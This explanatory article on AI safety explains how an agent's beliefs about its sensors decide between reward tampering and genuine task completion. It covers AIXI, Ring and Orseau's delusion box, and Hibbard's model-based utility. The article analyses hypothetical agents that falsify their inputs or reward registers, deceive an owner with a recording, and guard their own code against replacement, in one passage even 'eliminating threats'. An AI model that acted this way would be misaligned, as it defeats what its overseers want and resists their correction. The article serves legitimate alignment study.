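# How an agent's beliefs about its sensors decide whether it protects the sensors or the world

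## Percepts, world models and the rule that links them

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives data from its surroundings and chooses actions in response. A thermostat is a simple agent, and a warehouse robot or a share-trading program is a more complex one. An agent has no direct access to the state of the world. A thermostat relies on a voltage that varies with the temperature of a small piece of metal, and it heats the house well only while that voltage tracks the temperature of the rooms. If a lit table lamp beneath the thermostat warms the metal, the heating shuts off and the house goes cold.

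Every agent that learns through sensors relies on some assumption about how its data relate to the physical world. The assumption matters for AI safety because people nearly always want an AI system to bring about something in the world, but the system is trained and scored on its data. A capable enough agent may be able to change the data without changing what they measure. Whether it does so depends partly on what its goal is about and partly on what it believes about its sensors, and these are easy to confuse. The problem arises even for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximizing learner, and is clearest in the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

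("Want" and "believe" are shorthand here. An agent wants whatever its rule of choice maximizes, and it believes whatever probabilities go into that rule.)

### From the world to the register

A *percept* is a piece of data that an agent receives and updates on, such as a camera frame or a reward number. For a driver, the position of the fuel needle is a percept, but the amount of petrol in the tank is not. Percepts can also come from inside the agent. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) counts a program's reading of its own memory use among the data it can learn from.

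The *register* is the physical memory location that holds a percept or a reward before the agent reads it. A car's odometer similarly holds the mileage that a buyer reads. A seller who winds it back changes that number but not the wear on the engine.

The *reward channel* is the whole physical path by which a reward reaches the agent, from the event being scored to the register. For example, if a child gets a sticker on a chart for tidying her room, the channel runs from the room through the parent's glance round the door to the chart on the fridge. She can get her sticker by tidying, by pushing the toys under the bed before the parent looks, or by taking one from the drawer. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a similar case with more steps. The task is to put one apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button when they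 see it there. A capable AI could fool the person with a fake apricot, get hold of the button, change how the button affects the AI's input, or take over that input directly.

Things far from the agent along such a path, like the apricot, are *distal*, and things near it, like the camera image and the register, are *proximal*. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways of interfering with the path. *Input tampering* changes what the sensors receive or report without changing the thing they are meant to measure. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. *Reward-function tampering* changes the rule or program that turns observations into reward. Their example is an agent that gets wireless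 updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

### World models and bridges

A *world model* is the agent's representation of what exists and how it changes, including things it does not perceive. If someone leaves a pan of water heating on the stove and goes upstairs, their world model still represents the water as getting hotter.

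A world model can't predict percepts on its own, because it describes things like pans and temperatures, while percepts consist of pixels and numbers. The agent also needs a belief about which physical states go with which percepts. Bensinger calls this belief a *bridge hypothesis* if it is uncertain and revisable, and a *bridge axiom* if it is built in and no evidence can revise it. Suppose that a bathroom scale shows three kilos more than last week. A person who wonders whether the scale is standing on the edge of the bath mat is treating the link between its reading and their body weight as a hypothesis. A person who could not consider that possibility would have a bridge axiom.

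A Markov kernel is a convenient way to write such a link down. For each state *w* of the world, it gives a probability P(*s* | *w*) to each state *s* of the sensor. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016), a paper on how an organism's or robot's body shapes the world it can perceive, uses a kernel to describe the sensor as it is. An agent with a bridge axiom reasons with one fixed kernel, whether or not it matches the sensor. An agent with bridge hypotheses spreads its belief over several kernels and shifts it as percepts come in.

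In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) sketch an agent with self-knowledge available through introspection, hypotheses about what the universe is like, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They are not sure this is the right structure, and remark that it is certainly not how one imagines babies learning. The sketch is part of a wider contrast in their survey between Cartesian and naturalized agents. A *Cartesian agent* models itself as separate from the physical world and connected to it only by input and output channels, like someone playing a video game through a screen and a controller. A *naturalized agent* models itself, including its sensors, as part of the physical world, so its world model includes the camera as an object that can get wet or point at the wrong wall.

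### Percept goals and world goals

A *percept goal* is a goal whose satisfaction is computed from percepts alone. A *world goal* is one whose satisfaction is computed from states in the agent's world model.

In April 2026, a thermometer at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport served people with percept goals and people with world goals. Traders on the betting site Polymarket could bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, and the airport's reading settled the bets. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reported that on the evening of April 15 the reading jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18 °C would not be the day's maximum. Météo-France, the national forecasting service, suspected tampering and complained to the police. Such a bet has the form of a percept goal because it pays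 according to the reading, whatever the actual temperature. Flight crews have a world goal, and a false reading can only mislead them. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* explained that crews need the temperature to calculate take-off distance and climb rate and to decide whether a plane needs frost treatment.

It can be hard to know which kind of goal a machine has learned. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is by showing it strawberries through a webcam. By "strawberry", the teacher means the object that causes the pixels. An AI that learned the pattern of pixels instead could meet its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

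An agent can compute whether a world goal is satisfied only from its *model* of the world. Even when the goal is about the right thing, the agent can therefore fail to achieve it because it is mistaken about its sensors.

### A constructed example: the robot and the tank

The following case is constructed. Its numbers serve only to make the arithmetic easy.

A robot should keep the water in a tank above a painted line. A camera faces the tank, and a small program sets a register to 1 when the image shows water above the line and to 0 when it does not. The robot's percept is a 1 or a 0. At the start the water is below the line and nothing covers the lens. The robot can do one of three things:

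- **Fill** opens a valve, and brings the water above the line with probability 0.9.
- **Photo** puts a picture of a full tank before the lens. The picture holds with probability 0.95.
- **Write** sets the register to 1 for certain, and touches neither the camera nor the water.

The robot might believe that its percept indicates the state of the tank, the image or the register. Under the first of these bridge hypotheses, the percept is 1 exactly when the water is above the line. On an ordinary day, all three predict the same percepts, because a full tank produces an image of a full tank and that image sets the register to 1.

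Take first a robot with a percept goal: it wants percept 1. The table gives the probability that each action achieves this.

| Action | If the percept reports the tank | If it reports the image | If it reports the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | **0.9** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Photo | 0 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
| Write | 0 | 0 | **1.0** |

Fill scores 0.9 in every column because real water changes the tank, the image and the register. Photo changes the image and the register but not the tank, and Write changes only the register. So Fill is best in the tank column, Photo in the image column and Write in the register column. The goal is the same in all three, but the robot acts on the water, the lens or the memory depending on what it believes about its percept.

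Photo and Write have counterparts in the formal literature. For Photo, Everitt and colleagues' reward-tampering paper uses the case of a picture placed in front of the camera to show why a definition of input tampering has to mention the feature that the task is about. The camera still works as its makers intended, but its image no longer depends on the tank. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a compact notation for Write. A judge who sees the true state *s* gives an inner reward *ř*, but the agent sees only *r* = *d*ₛ(*ř*), where the function *d*ₛ depends on the state that the agent's own action has helped to bring about. An agent that alters its reward sensor to always report 1 has produced a state in which *d*ₛ(*ř*) = 1 for every *ř*.

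Now let the robot be unsure. Give the tank, image and register hypotheses the probabilities *t*, *i* and *r*, which sum to 1. (This *r* is a probability and has nothing to do with the reward above.) The chance of percept 1 is then

- 0.9 for Fill,
- 0.95 × (*i* + *r*) for Photo,
- *r* for Write.

Photo beats Fill only when *i* + *r* exceeds 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947, so the robot must be almost certain that its percept does not reflect the tank's state. Write beats Fill only when *r* exceeds 0.9. With belief split evenly, Fill scores 0.9, Photo 0.633 and Write 0.333, so the robot fills the tank.

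Doubt about the sensor is a weak safeguard here if the robot acts repeatedly and can learn. Suppose the tank drains and the register resets after every round. Starting from the even split, the robot can try Write once, with an expected loss of 0.9 − 0.333, or about 0.567, in that round. By its own estimate, there is a 1/3 chance that the percept will be 1, which would rule out the other two hypotheses. The robot could then use Write in every later round and gain 0.1 a round over Fill. The expected gain is therefore 0.033 for each later round, which outweighs the initial loss if more than 17 rounds remain afterwards. The experiment will succeed, because the robot does in fact read its percept from the register.

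Teaching a goal by example can similarly favour a concept closer to the agent's sensors than the intended one. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The concept "whatever gets the button pressed" fits the record of presses better than "strawberry" because it also covers the times her finger slipped.

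### The same tank with a world goal

Give the robot the goal "water above the line" instead, and ask how likely each action is to achieve that.

| Action | If the percept reports the tank | If it reports the image | If it reports the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| Photo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fill is the best action in every column, so it is best however the robot divides its belief among them. Even if the robot becomes certain that its percept reports the register, it gains no reason to use Write, because putting a 1 in the register does not raise the water.

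The bridge hypothesis still matters, though. Suppose the water is low and a photograph of the full tank slides off a shelf by accident and covers the lens. The register goes to 1, and a robot that is certain the percept reflects the tank's water level concludes that the water is above the line and stops filling.

A robot that takes its percept to report the image can do better. Say it has been a while since the last filling, so that before looking the robot gives only a 0.2 chance that the water is still above the line. Say it also allows a 0.05 chance that a picture of a full tank is covering the lens. After a percept of 1, Bayes' rule puts the probability of enough water at

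0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

That leaves about one chance in six that the tank is low, which may well be enough to justify checking the lens. Combining a forecast from the world model with a reading from an imperfect sensor is called filtering, a standard textbook topic covered in the online textbook section *2.4 Acting with Reasoning*. The robot that is certain about the tank does the same calculation with 0 in place of 0.05 and gets 1, however many dry days have passed.

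The form of the goal determines whether the robot is after a percept or a state of the tank. The bridge hypothesis determines what a percept of 1 is evidence of and, if the robot has a percept goal, which part of the world it acts on. The robot's behavior doesn't always reveal which goal it has. A robot that wants a percept of 1 and believes the percept reflects the state of the tank fills the tank exactly as a robot with the world goal does, until that belief changes.

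### Two senses of protecting a sensor

People speak of "protecting the sensor" in two different cases. Suppose a caretaker finds the robot keeping people away from its camera. The robot may want the water above the line and be guarding the camera as a source of information, because it needs a clear view to know when to open the valve. It would then remove any photograph it found on the lens. Or its goal may be the camera's input itself, and it may have put a photograph on the lens to falsify that input. In that case, the caretaker who comes to clean the lens is a threat to its goal.

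Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the difference a formal basis. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are the agent's decisions and others are the quantities it maximizes. The agent has an "intervention incentive" on a node *X* if it could do strictly better when allowed to set how *X* behaves:

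max over policies and interventions on *X* of expected utility > max over policies alone.

The running example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It cannot measure physical activity, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. More exercise would improve fitness whatever the system recommended, so the incentive to influence exercise is an incentive for direct control. Better tracker firmware helps only through the system's decision, because a more accurate step count allows a better recommendation, so the incentive to improve the firmware is an incentive for information. Forcing the step count to a particular number has a value of exactly 0, although controlling how accurately it tracks activity can be worth something.

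The tank robot with the world goal treats its register as the calorie system treats the step count. It gains nothing by forcing the register to 1, but it can gain a good deal by making the register more accurate. The robot that wants percept 1 and knows that it reads the register gains 0.1 more by forcing a 1 than by filling the tank honestly, and it gains nothing from accuracy for its own sake.

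These incentives describe what would benefit the agent if it had the power to do it, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of what it will do. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argues that the 2019 definitions overstate the incentives that shape an agent's policy, and replaces them with narrower ones. The difference between wanting a reading to be accurate and wanting it to be high does not depend on the 2019 definitions.

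Both motives can be at work in one agent. If the robot that wants percept 1 also steers by the same camera, a photograph over the lens stops it from seeing anything else. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that uses the same observations as its reward function has some reason of this kind not to tamper with them, and that the reason disappears when the two use different observations. A separate camera for scoring the tank would make Photo more attractive to this robot, because it could cover that camera and still see to steer.

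A world goal also doesn't guarantee that an agent will look after its sensors. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agents whose utility comes from a learned model of the environment will generally keep their observations intact, because they need accurate estimates of the things they value. He makes an exception for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate learned model can predict everything without observing it. If the tank lost exactly one litre an hour and the valve never stuck, the robot could fill it on a schedule and would have no reason to wipe the lens.

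## Agents whose goal is their own input, 2000 to 2011

The tank robot was given only three hypotheses about its percept. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It also has a percept goal, because the reward it maximizes is a number it receives with the rest of its data.

### Solomonoff induction

AIXI learns by a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting a sequence of bits. Soares (2015) describes a simple version in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Each turn, an environment sends the agent one bit, and the agent states the probability that the next bit will be a 1. Any computer program that prints bits counts as a possible environment. A program *n* bits long starts with the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. When a bit arrives, the agent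 discards every program that would have printed a different bit. It then predicts the next bit from the weights of the remaining programs.

Suppose the agent has seen 010101 and only two programs still fit: a 10-bit program that prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program that prints 01 three times and then only 1s. The short program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the long one, so the agent predicts that the next bit will be 0 with probability 1,024/1,025. If the next bit is 1 instead, the agent rules out the short program and uses the long one for all further predictions.

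The preference for short programs is a form of Ockham's razor, but it also has a practical reason. The number of possible programs doubles with every bit of length, so any single long one must have a small weight. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable probability distribution generates the bits.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter added actions to this scheme. Each turn, the agent sends an action to the environment and gets back a percept with two parts, a reward between 0 and 1 and some other data. The agent keeps the same weights on programs, but each program now takes the agent's past actions as input. If *h* is the history so far, the value of an action *a* is

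V(*h*, *a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × [ *r*(*o*) + maxₐ′ V(*hao*, *a*′) ].

Here *o* is a possible next percept, P(*o* | *h*, *a*) is the probability that the surviving programs together assign to *o*, and *r*(*o*) is the reward in *o*. AIXI adds that reward to the value of the best action it could take afterwards, and repeats the calculation for every later turn up to a fixed horizon. It then takes the action with the highest total.

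Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2018) point out in *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* that the equation is uncomputable in general, so no computer could run this procedure, however fast. Yudkowsky and Muhia, in *AIXI*, compare the agent to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics lesson, which is unrealistic but makes more complicated cases easier to understand.

AIXI's goal is a sum of reward percepts because its possible environments, which are programs, have only percepts in common. One program might simulate atoms, another a chessboard, and a third something people have no word for. A goal like "water above the line" would have no meaning in most of them. But every program has to output a percept, so Hutter can score the agent in all of them by including the reward in the percept. Soares describes the problem AIXI solves as that of an agent trying to maximize "sensory rewards".

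AIXI has no separate bridge hypothesis either. Each program contains its own rule for turning the states that it simulates into percepts. For the tank, one program might simulate the water and print 1 when it is above the line. Another might simulate the register and print whatever is in it. AIXI tells them apart only when their outputs differ, and until then it gives more weight to the shorter one. (The LessWrong wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* reports a further charge, that AIXI is a Cartesian agent.)

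### Early arguments about the reward channel

Several people saw problems with giving an agent its goal through its percepts before anyone published a formal argument.

In an April 2002 post titled *Re: decision theory papers*, a contributor to an online discussion of decision theory wrote that a formalism should allow objectives about the environment's internal state, not only about the information the agent receives. Otherwise it could not explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. The contributor expected allowing such objectives to be very difficult, because it would require a theory of what goes on inside arbitrary programs, and very little such theory existed.

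Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback if there was nobody to manipulate. But he thought AIXI would probably resist hacking it, much as most people stay away from hard drugs, because the hack was unlikely to improve its long-term survival.

Members of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and its consequences, were more worried. In October 2004 they discussed the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Wei Dai objected that someone could define the utility function carelessly, a problem he said was inherited from AIXI. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* that this was the whole problem of "Friendly AI", his term for safe and beneficial AI.

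Yudkowsky applied the worry to AIXI's rewards on the same list in January 2005. According to a summary by AlexMennen on the LessWrong wiki (2013), he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. If a user gives rewards by pressing a button, the training may seem to work until AIXI can press the button itself.

Hutter's reply depends on how far ahead AIXI looks. Soares describes a button that takes away 1 point when pressed, gives 10 points *h* turns later, and takes away 100 points on the turn after that. An AIXI with a horizon of *h* turns presses it again and again, because at each decision the 100-point loss is one turn beyond its horizon. Damage to the agent's long-term survival could restrain it only if the damage came within that horizon. Hutter's reply also assumes that controlling one's own reward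 is dangerous in the way drugs are.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned the worry into a formal model. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything that the agent is supposed to deal with, and a delusion box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. Each action *a* has two parts: an ordinary action *a*ᵉ and a short program *d*. The inner environment receives *a*ᵉ and responds with an observation *o*ᵉ. The box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives only the result:

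*o* = *d*(*a*, *o*ᵉ).

At first, the program passes every observation and reward through unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that turns every observation into a picture of a full tank, or every reward into a 1. The agent can therefore use the box to do either Photo or Write from the tank example, and the box works every time.

The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to assign the probability that a box exists, P(DB), whatever value the argument needs. They also assume the inner environment can't tamper with the box's program. They present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems and proofs, although they say they give proofs where possible.

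The four agents that face the box all plan as AIXI does, with some prior probability ρ over environment programs. They differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it values | Which future turns count | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in each percept | All turns up to a horizon, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 on the turn when its percepts first pass a fixed test, otherwise 0 | All, but each turn of delay halves the value | Yes |
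| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each percept that it predicts correctly | All turns up to a horizon, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), which rises as the history *h* rules out more environments | Only the turn at the horizon | Not consistently |

### When the reward seeker uses the box

The reward-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau call the reinforcement-learning agent, can program the box to report a reward of 1 on every turn. Let *r̄* be the average reward per turn that the agent expects if a box exists and the agent leaves it alone.

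If the box exists, an agent that tries to use it gets a reward of 1 per turn. Its expected reward per turn is therefore at least P(DB), the probability that the box exists, even if it gets nothing when there is no box.

If the agent doesn't try, it gets *r̄* in the case where a box exists. Where no box exists, it can't get more than 1, the maximum reward. Its expected reward is therefore at most

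P(DB) × *r̄* + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − *r̄*).

Using the box is certain to be better once the first quantity exceeds the second:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − *r̄*),

which rearranges to

**P(DB) > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).**

An agent that earns 0.5 per turn by honest means will use the box by the time P(DB) passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that earns 0.9 will do so by the time P(DB) passes 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The better an agent does at its intended task, the more certain it must be that the box exists, because it has less to gain from using it. But the threshold is below 1 for any agent that earns less than the maximum, so enough evidence of a box will always raise P(DB) above the threshold.

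The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches. The agent may well switch sooner, because the formula generously assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward whenever there is no box. If the agent expects honest work to earn *r̄* whether or not there is a box, it switches as soon as P(DB) exceeds *r̄*, which is 0.5 in the first example and 0.9 in the second. The tank robot's threshold for Write follows the same rule.

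*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper that Hutter co-wrote, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". This claim is slightly stronger than their 2011 argument, which assumes the agent has already found good evidence of a box. Whether AIXI finds such evidence depends on its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can misbehave drastically under an unlucky choice of universal machine, which is in effect the programming language in which AIXI measures program length. A prior that discouraged AIXI from trying the relevant actions could keep it from ever discovering the box.

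### Why two other agents use the box and one doesn't

The goal-seeking agent loses half the value of its goal with every turn of delay, so it favors quicker routes. Suppose its goal is to receive a certain series of images of the tank filling up. Producing the real images takes 10 turns, and forging them with the delusion box takes 3. The honest route is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰ and the forgery at least P(DB) × 2⁻³, so the agent uses the box if P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. In general, the threshold is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of turns that forging saves. If forging saves no time, the threshold is 1, which P(DB) cannot exceed, so this argument does not show that the agent would use the box.

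The name "goal-seeking" is misleading here. The agent's goal is a test on its percepts, so a perfect forgery achieves the goal rather than faking it. Ring and Orseau did not examine an agent whose goal was about the water itself, and their result says nothing about whether such an agent would use the box. (Hibbard's reply, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, was to compute the agent's utility from its model of the environment.)

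The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to make its input easy to predict. Each mistake rules out at least half of the weight on the environments that still fit, so an agent needs fewer mistakes to learn a simple fact than a complicated one. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while all the environments with a box together have a weight of 2⁻²⁰. The agent might make about 1,000 mistakes before it knew exactly which environment it was in, but only about 20 before it was confident that there was a box. It can then have the box print only zeros and predict them all correctly.

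The knowledge-seeking agent wants its percepts to rule out as many environments as possible. If it programs the box to print zeros, it already knows what it will see, so the zeros rule out nothing further. At best it learns that its environment contains a box. It can learn which such environment it is in from the inner environment's observations, so it has a reason to leave them unaltered. Ring and Orseau argue only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, and their argument covers an agent that already knows the true environment and plans accordingly. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

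The knowledge seeker also has a percept goal by the definitions used for the tank robot, because its utility depends only on its history and its prior. A percept goal therefore doesn't always lead to tampering. It leads to tampering when the agent can manufacture the percepts it wants, and a knowledge seeker can't do this because it wants to be surprised and can't be surprised by a message it wrote.

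### A reward seeker that can lose its code

So far, the agents had nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing could harm them. A companion paper, Orseau and Ring (2011), *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, had begun to remove that protection. According to Ring and Orseau, it let the environment read the agent's code but not change it, and let the agent modify itself. An agent could therefore stop pursuing its original utility function, and in that sense it had become mortal. The delusion box paper also lets the environment rewrite the code.

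For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 on every turn that its code is the same as at the start, and 0 otherwise. They then examine a simple case in which a reward seeker has a delusion box and the environment can replace the agent's code with only one alternative, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The box can change the reward part of the agent's percept, but the other part still gives accurate information about the inner environment.

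While its code is intact, the best reward seeker sets the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1. If the environment replaces the code, the reward is 0. The survival agent likewise gets a utility of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so with the same horizon, the two agents behave identically. The argument covers only this special case and an agent that knows its environment fully, but Ring and Orseau think that real reward seekers with access to a box could behave the same way under reasonable circumstances.

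This reward seeker differs from a drug user, who may lose the ability to look after himself, because it can still reason and see the world accurately. It can fix its reward at 1 and devote all its other actions to keeping it there. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker are worse off, because they have to replace the observations that would warn them of danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before switching on the box.

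An agent whose only goal is to survive can also become very cautious. In one example, action 0 deletes the agent's code for a single turn, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

The reward seeker guards its code because it predicts what any replacement code would do but judges the results by its present utility function. Everitt et al. (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent evaluates the future in this way. This protects the goal the agent already has, so an agent whose goal is a high reward percept also protects its reason for using the box.

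In the model, only the agent's code can be damaged, because an infinitely fast device outside the world runs it and the inner environment can't reach the box. A real tank robot would have a processor, a power supply and a memory chip, and damage to any of them could end its run of 1s. By the same reasoning, the robot would have grounds to guard all this hardware, although Ring and Orseau's argument does not formally cover this case. The water would matter to the robot only if it threatened to reach the electronics.

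The knowledge seeker also has to keep its code intact, since it can't learn much once something has replaced it. Survival alone isn't enough, because the agent gains nothing unless it sees something new. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, but they judge agents by whether they behave as designed. Few people would want this agent to control a tank, because it would open the valve only if it expected to learn something. It might also prefer to watch an endless series of coin tosses, since each toss would rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

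## Goals computed from a learned model of the world, 2011 to 2012

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey 2011), published in the same conference volume as the delusion box, proposed a different kind of goal. Dewey expected reward-maximizing agents to alter their surroundings to get rewards, whether or not the agents did what their designers intended.

### An agent that is unsure what to value

Dewey's alternative is an agent that gets no rewards and has to learn which utility function is the right one. Each candidate *U* gives a number to a whole interaction history *h*, which lists every action the agent has taken and every observation it has received. The designer supplies a pool of candidates and a rule P(*U* | *h*) for how probable each one is after a given history. The agent values a history at

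Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

and chooses the actions with the highest expected value.

Suppose the tank robot has to heat the water for its owner's fish. It assigns equal probability to goldfish, which need 20 °C, and tropical fish, which need 25 °C. Its heater is weak, so the robot can keep the water at 20 °C with probability 0.9 but at 25 °C with probability only 0.6. If it waits for the owner to say which fish are coming, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

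It could instead drown out the owner with a recording of his voice saying "goldfish". If P(*U* | *h*) treats those words as the owner's answer whatever their source, the recording raises expected utility to 0.9, and the robot plays it. But the history includes the robot's own actions, so a better rule can ignore an answer the robot played to itself. The odds then stay even, and playing the recording has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

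According to the LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading*, Dewey's agent doesn't tamper in the usual way because the rule P(*U* | *h*) defines which actions and observations may change its values. Tampering with hardware therefore doesn't automatically change them. However, the designer has to write a rule that handles every such kind of tampering correctly.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey and Bill Hibbard for utility functions that encode "value for states of affairs". The description fits Hibbard's proposal better, because Dewey's pool of utility functions can contain any function of the history, including one that only counts percepts of 1.

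### Hibbard's two steps

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) begins with an example about Hibbard's dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He cared about their happiness and judged it from his mental model, not from anything he could see, so he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate. Watching a film that evening wouldn't make it inaccurate, because he would use what he saw to update his beliefs about a make-believe world.

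His agents compute utility in two steps. First, they infer a model of the environment from the history *h*. A candidate model *q* is a program that can make random choices and has internal states the agent can't observe. P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would respond to the actions in *h* with the observations in *h*. The prior ρ(*q*) is 2^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the program's length in bits. The agent adopts the program with the largest product of the two:

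λ(*h*) = argmax_q P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*).

By Bayes' rule, this is the most probable program given the history. Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the observations are 1, 0, 1, then P(*h* | *q*) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would give 0.125. If the coin program were one bit shorter, its prior would be twice as large and the agent would adopt it instead.

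Call the adopted model *q*₀. The second step computes utility from its hidden states. Let *z* be a possible history of those states, such as the water level on each turn. Several such histories may be compatible with what the agent has done and seen, so P(*z* | *h*, *q*₀) gives the probability of each. The designer's function *u*(*h*, *z*) gives the utility if *z* is what happened. The utility of the history is then the average

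*u*(*h*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *h*, *q*₀) × *u*(*h*, *z*).

For the tank robot, *u*(*h*, *z*) is 1 if the water in *z* is now above the line and 0 otherwise. The robot that allowed for a photograph on its lens put the probability of enough water at 0.83 after a percept of 1, so its utility is 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0 = 0.83.

AIXI keeps every program that fits, while this agent keeps only the best one. The second step, rather than this difference, protects the agent from the delusion box. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments apply equally well to a reward seeker with a single model.

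The utility has to depend on actions as well as observations. Suppose the robot receives a 1 after Fill on Monday and a 1 after Photo on Tuesday. A function of observations alone would give both days the same utility. If the function also includes actions, the agent can use its model to infer that the water was above the line on Monday and below it on Tuesday. The agent needs the record of its actions to learn what they do, and later to work out which of its observations it has falsified.

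### The hidden variable

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each either 0 or 1. On every turn:

- *r* takes the value that *s* had on the turn before.
- *v* takes the value that *r* had on the turn before.
- *s* becomes 1 if *r* and *v* differed on the turn before, and 0 if they were equal. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value instead.

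The agent receives two observations, *o* and *p*. Normally *o* shows *s* and *p* shows *v*, while *r* stays hidden. The agent also sets four action variables, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Variable *a* is its guess at *r*, and *b* switches on a simple delusion box. While *b* is on, *o* shows *c* and *p* shows *d* instead. None of the agent's actions affects *s*, *r* or *v*.

Unless a chance reversal interrupts them, the variables usually run through a cycle of seven turns:

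| Turn | *s* (seen as *o*) | *r* (hidden) | *v* (seen as *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The designer doesn't know these rules and can't refer to *r* by name, so the goal describes it instead. Utility is 1 when *a* equals the environment variable that the agent does not observe in *o* or *p*, and 0 otherwise.

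At first, the agent follows a separate training function that makes it explore and learn. It finds that turns 1 and 4 look identical but lead to different observations, so the two visible values can't be the whole state. When it switches the box on for a few turns and then off again, the cycle usually continues from where it would have been without the box. So some hidden part of the state must track the position in the cycle, and the box doesn't affect that part.

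Hibbard argues that the shortest model that explains all this has three environment variables and the true rules. To check, he had a computer try 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He presents this as an argument rather than a proof, because the agent could always be unlucky. For instance, the chance reversals of *s* might coincide with certain guesses and lead the agent to conclude that guessing affects *s*.

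The agent learns, among other things, that *o* equals *c* when the box is on and *s* when it is off. This is a bridge hypothesis that includes the condition under which the percept stops reflecting the world.

After training, the agent matches the description to *r* and starts to pursue the goal. Its utility is the probability that its guess equals *r*. Since *r* always equals the previous *s*, an agent that saw *s* on the last turn guesses correctly every time. If it had the box on during that turn, it has to predict *s* from older observations and is right with probability 0.99. Unseen reversals accumulate, so the probability falls to about 0.96 after seven turns in a row with the box on, and to about 0.72 after seventy. Turning the box on has no benefit, because faking *o* and *p* doesn't change *r*, so the agent leaves it off.

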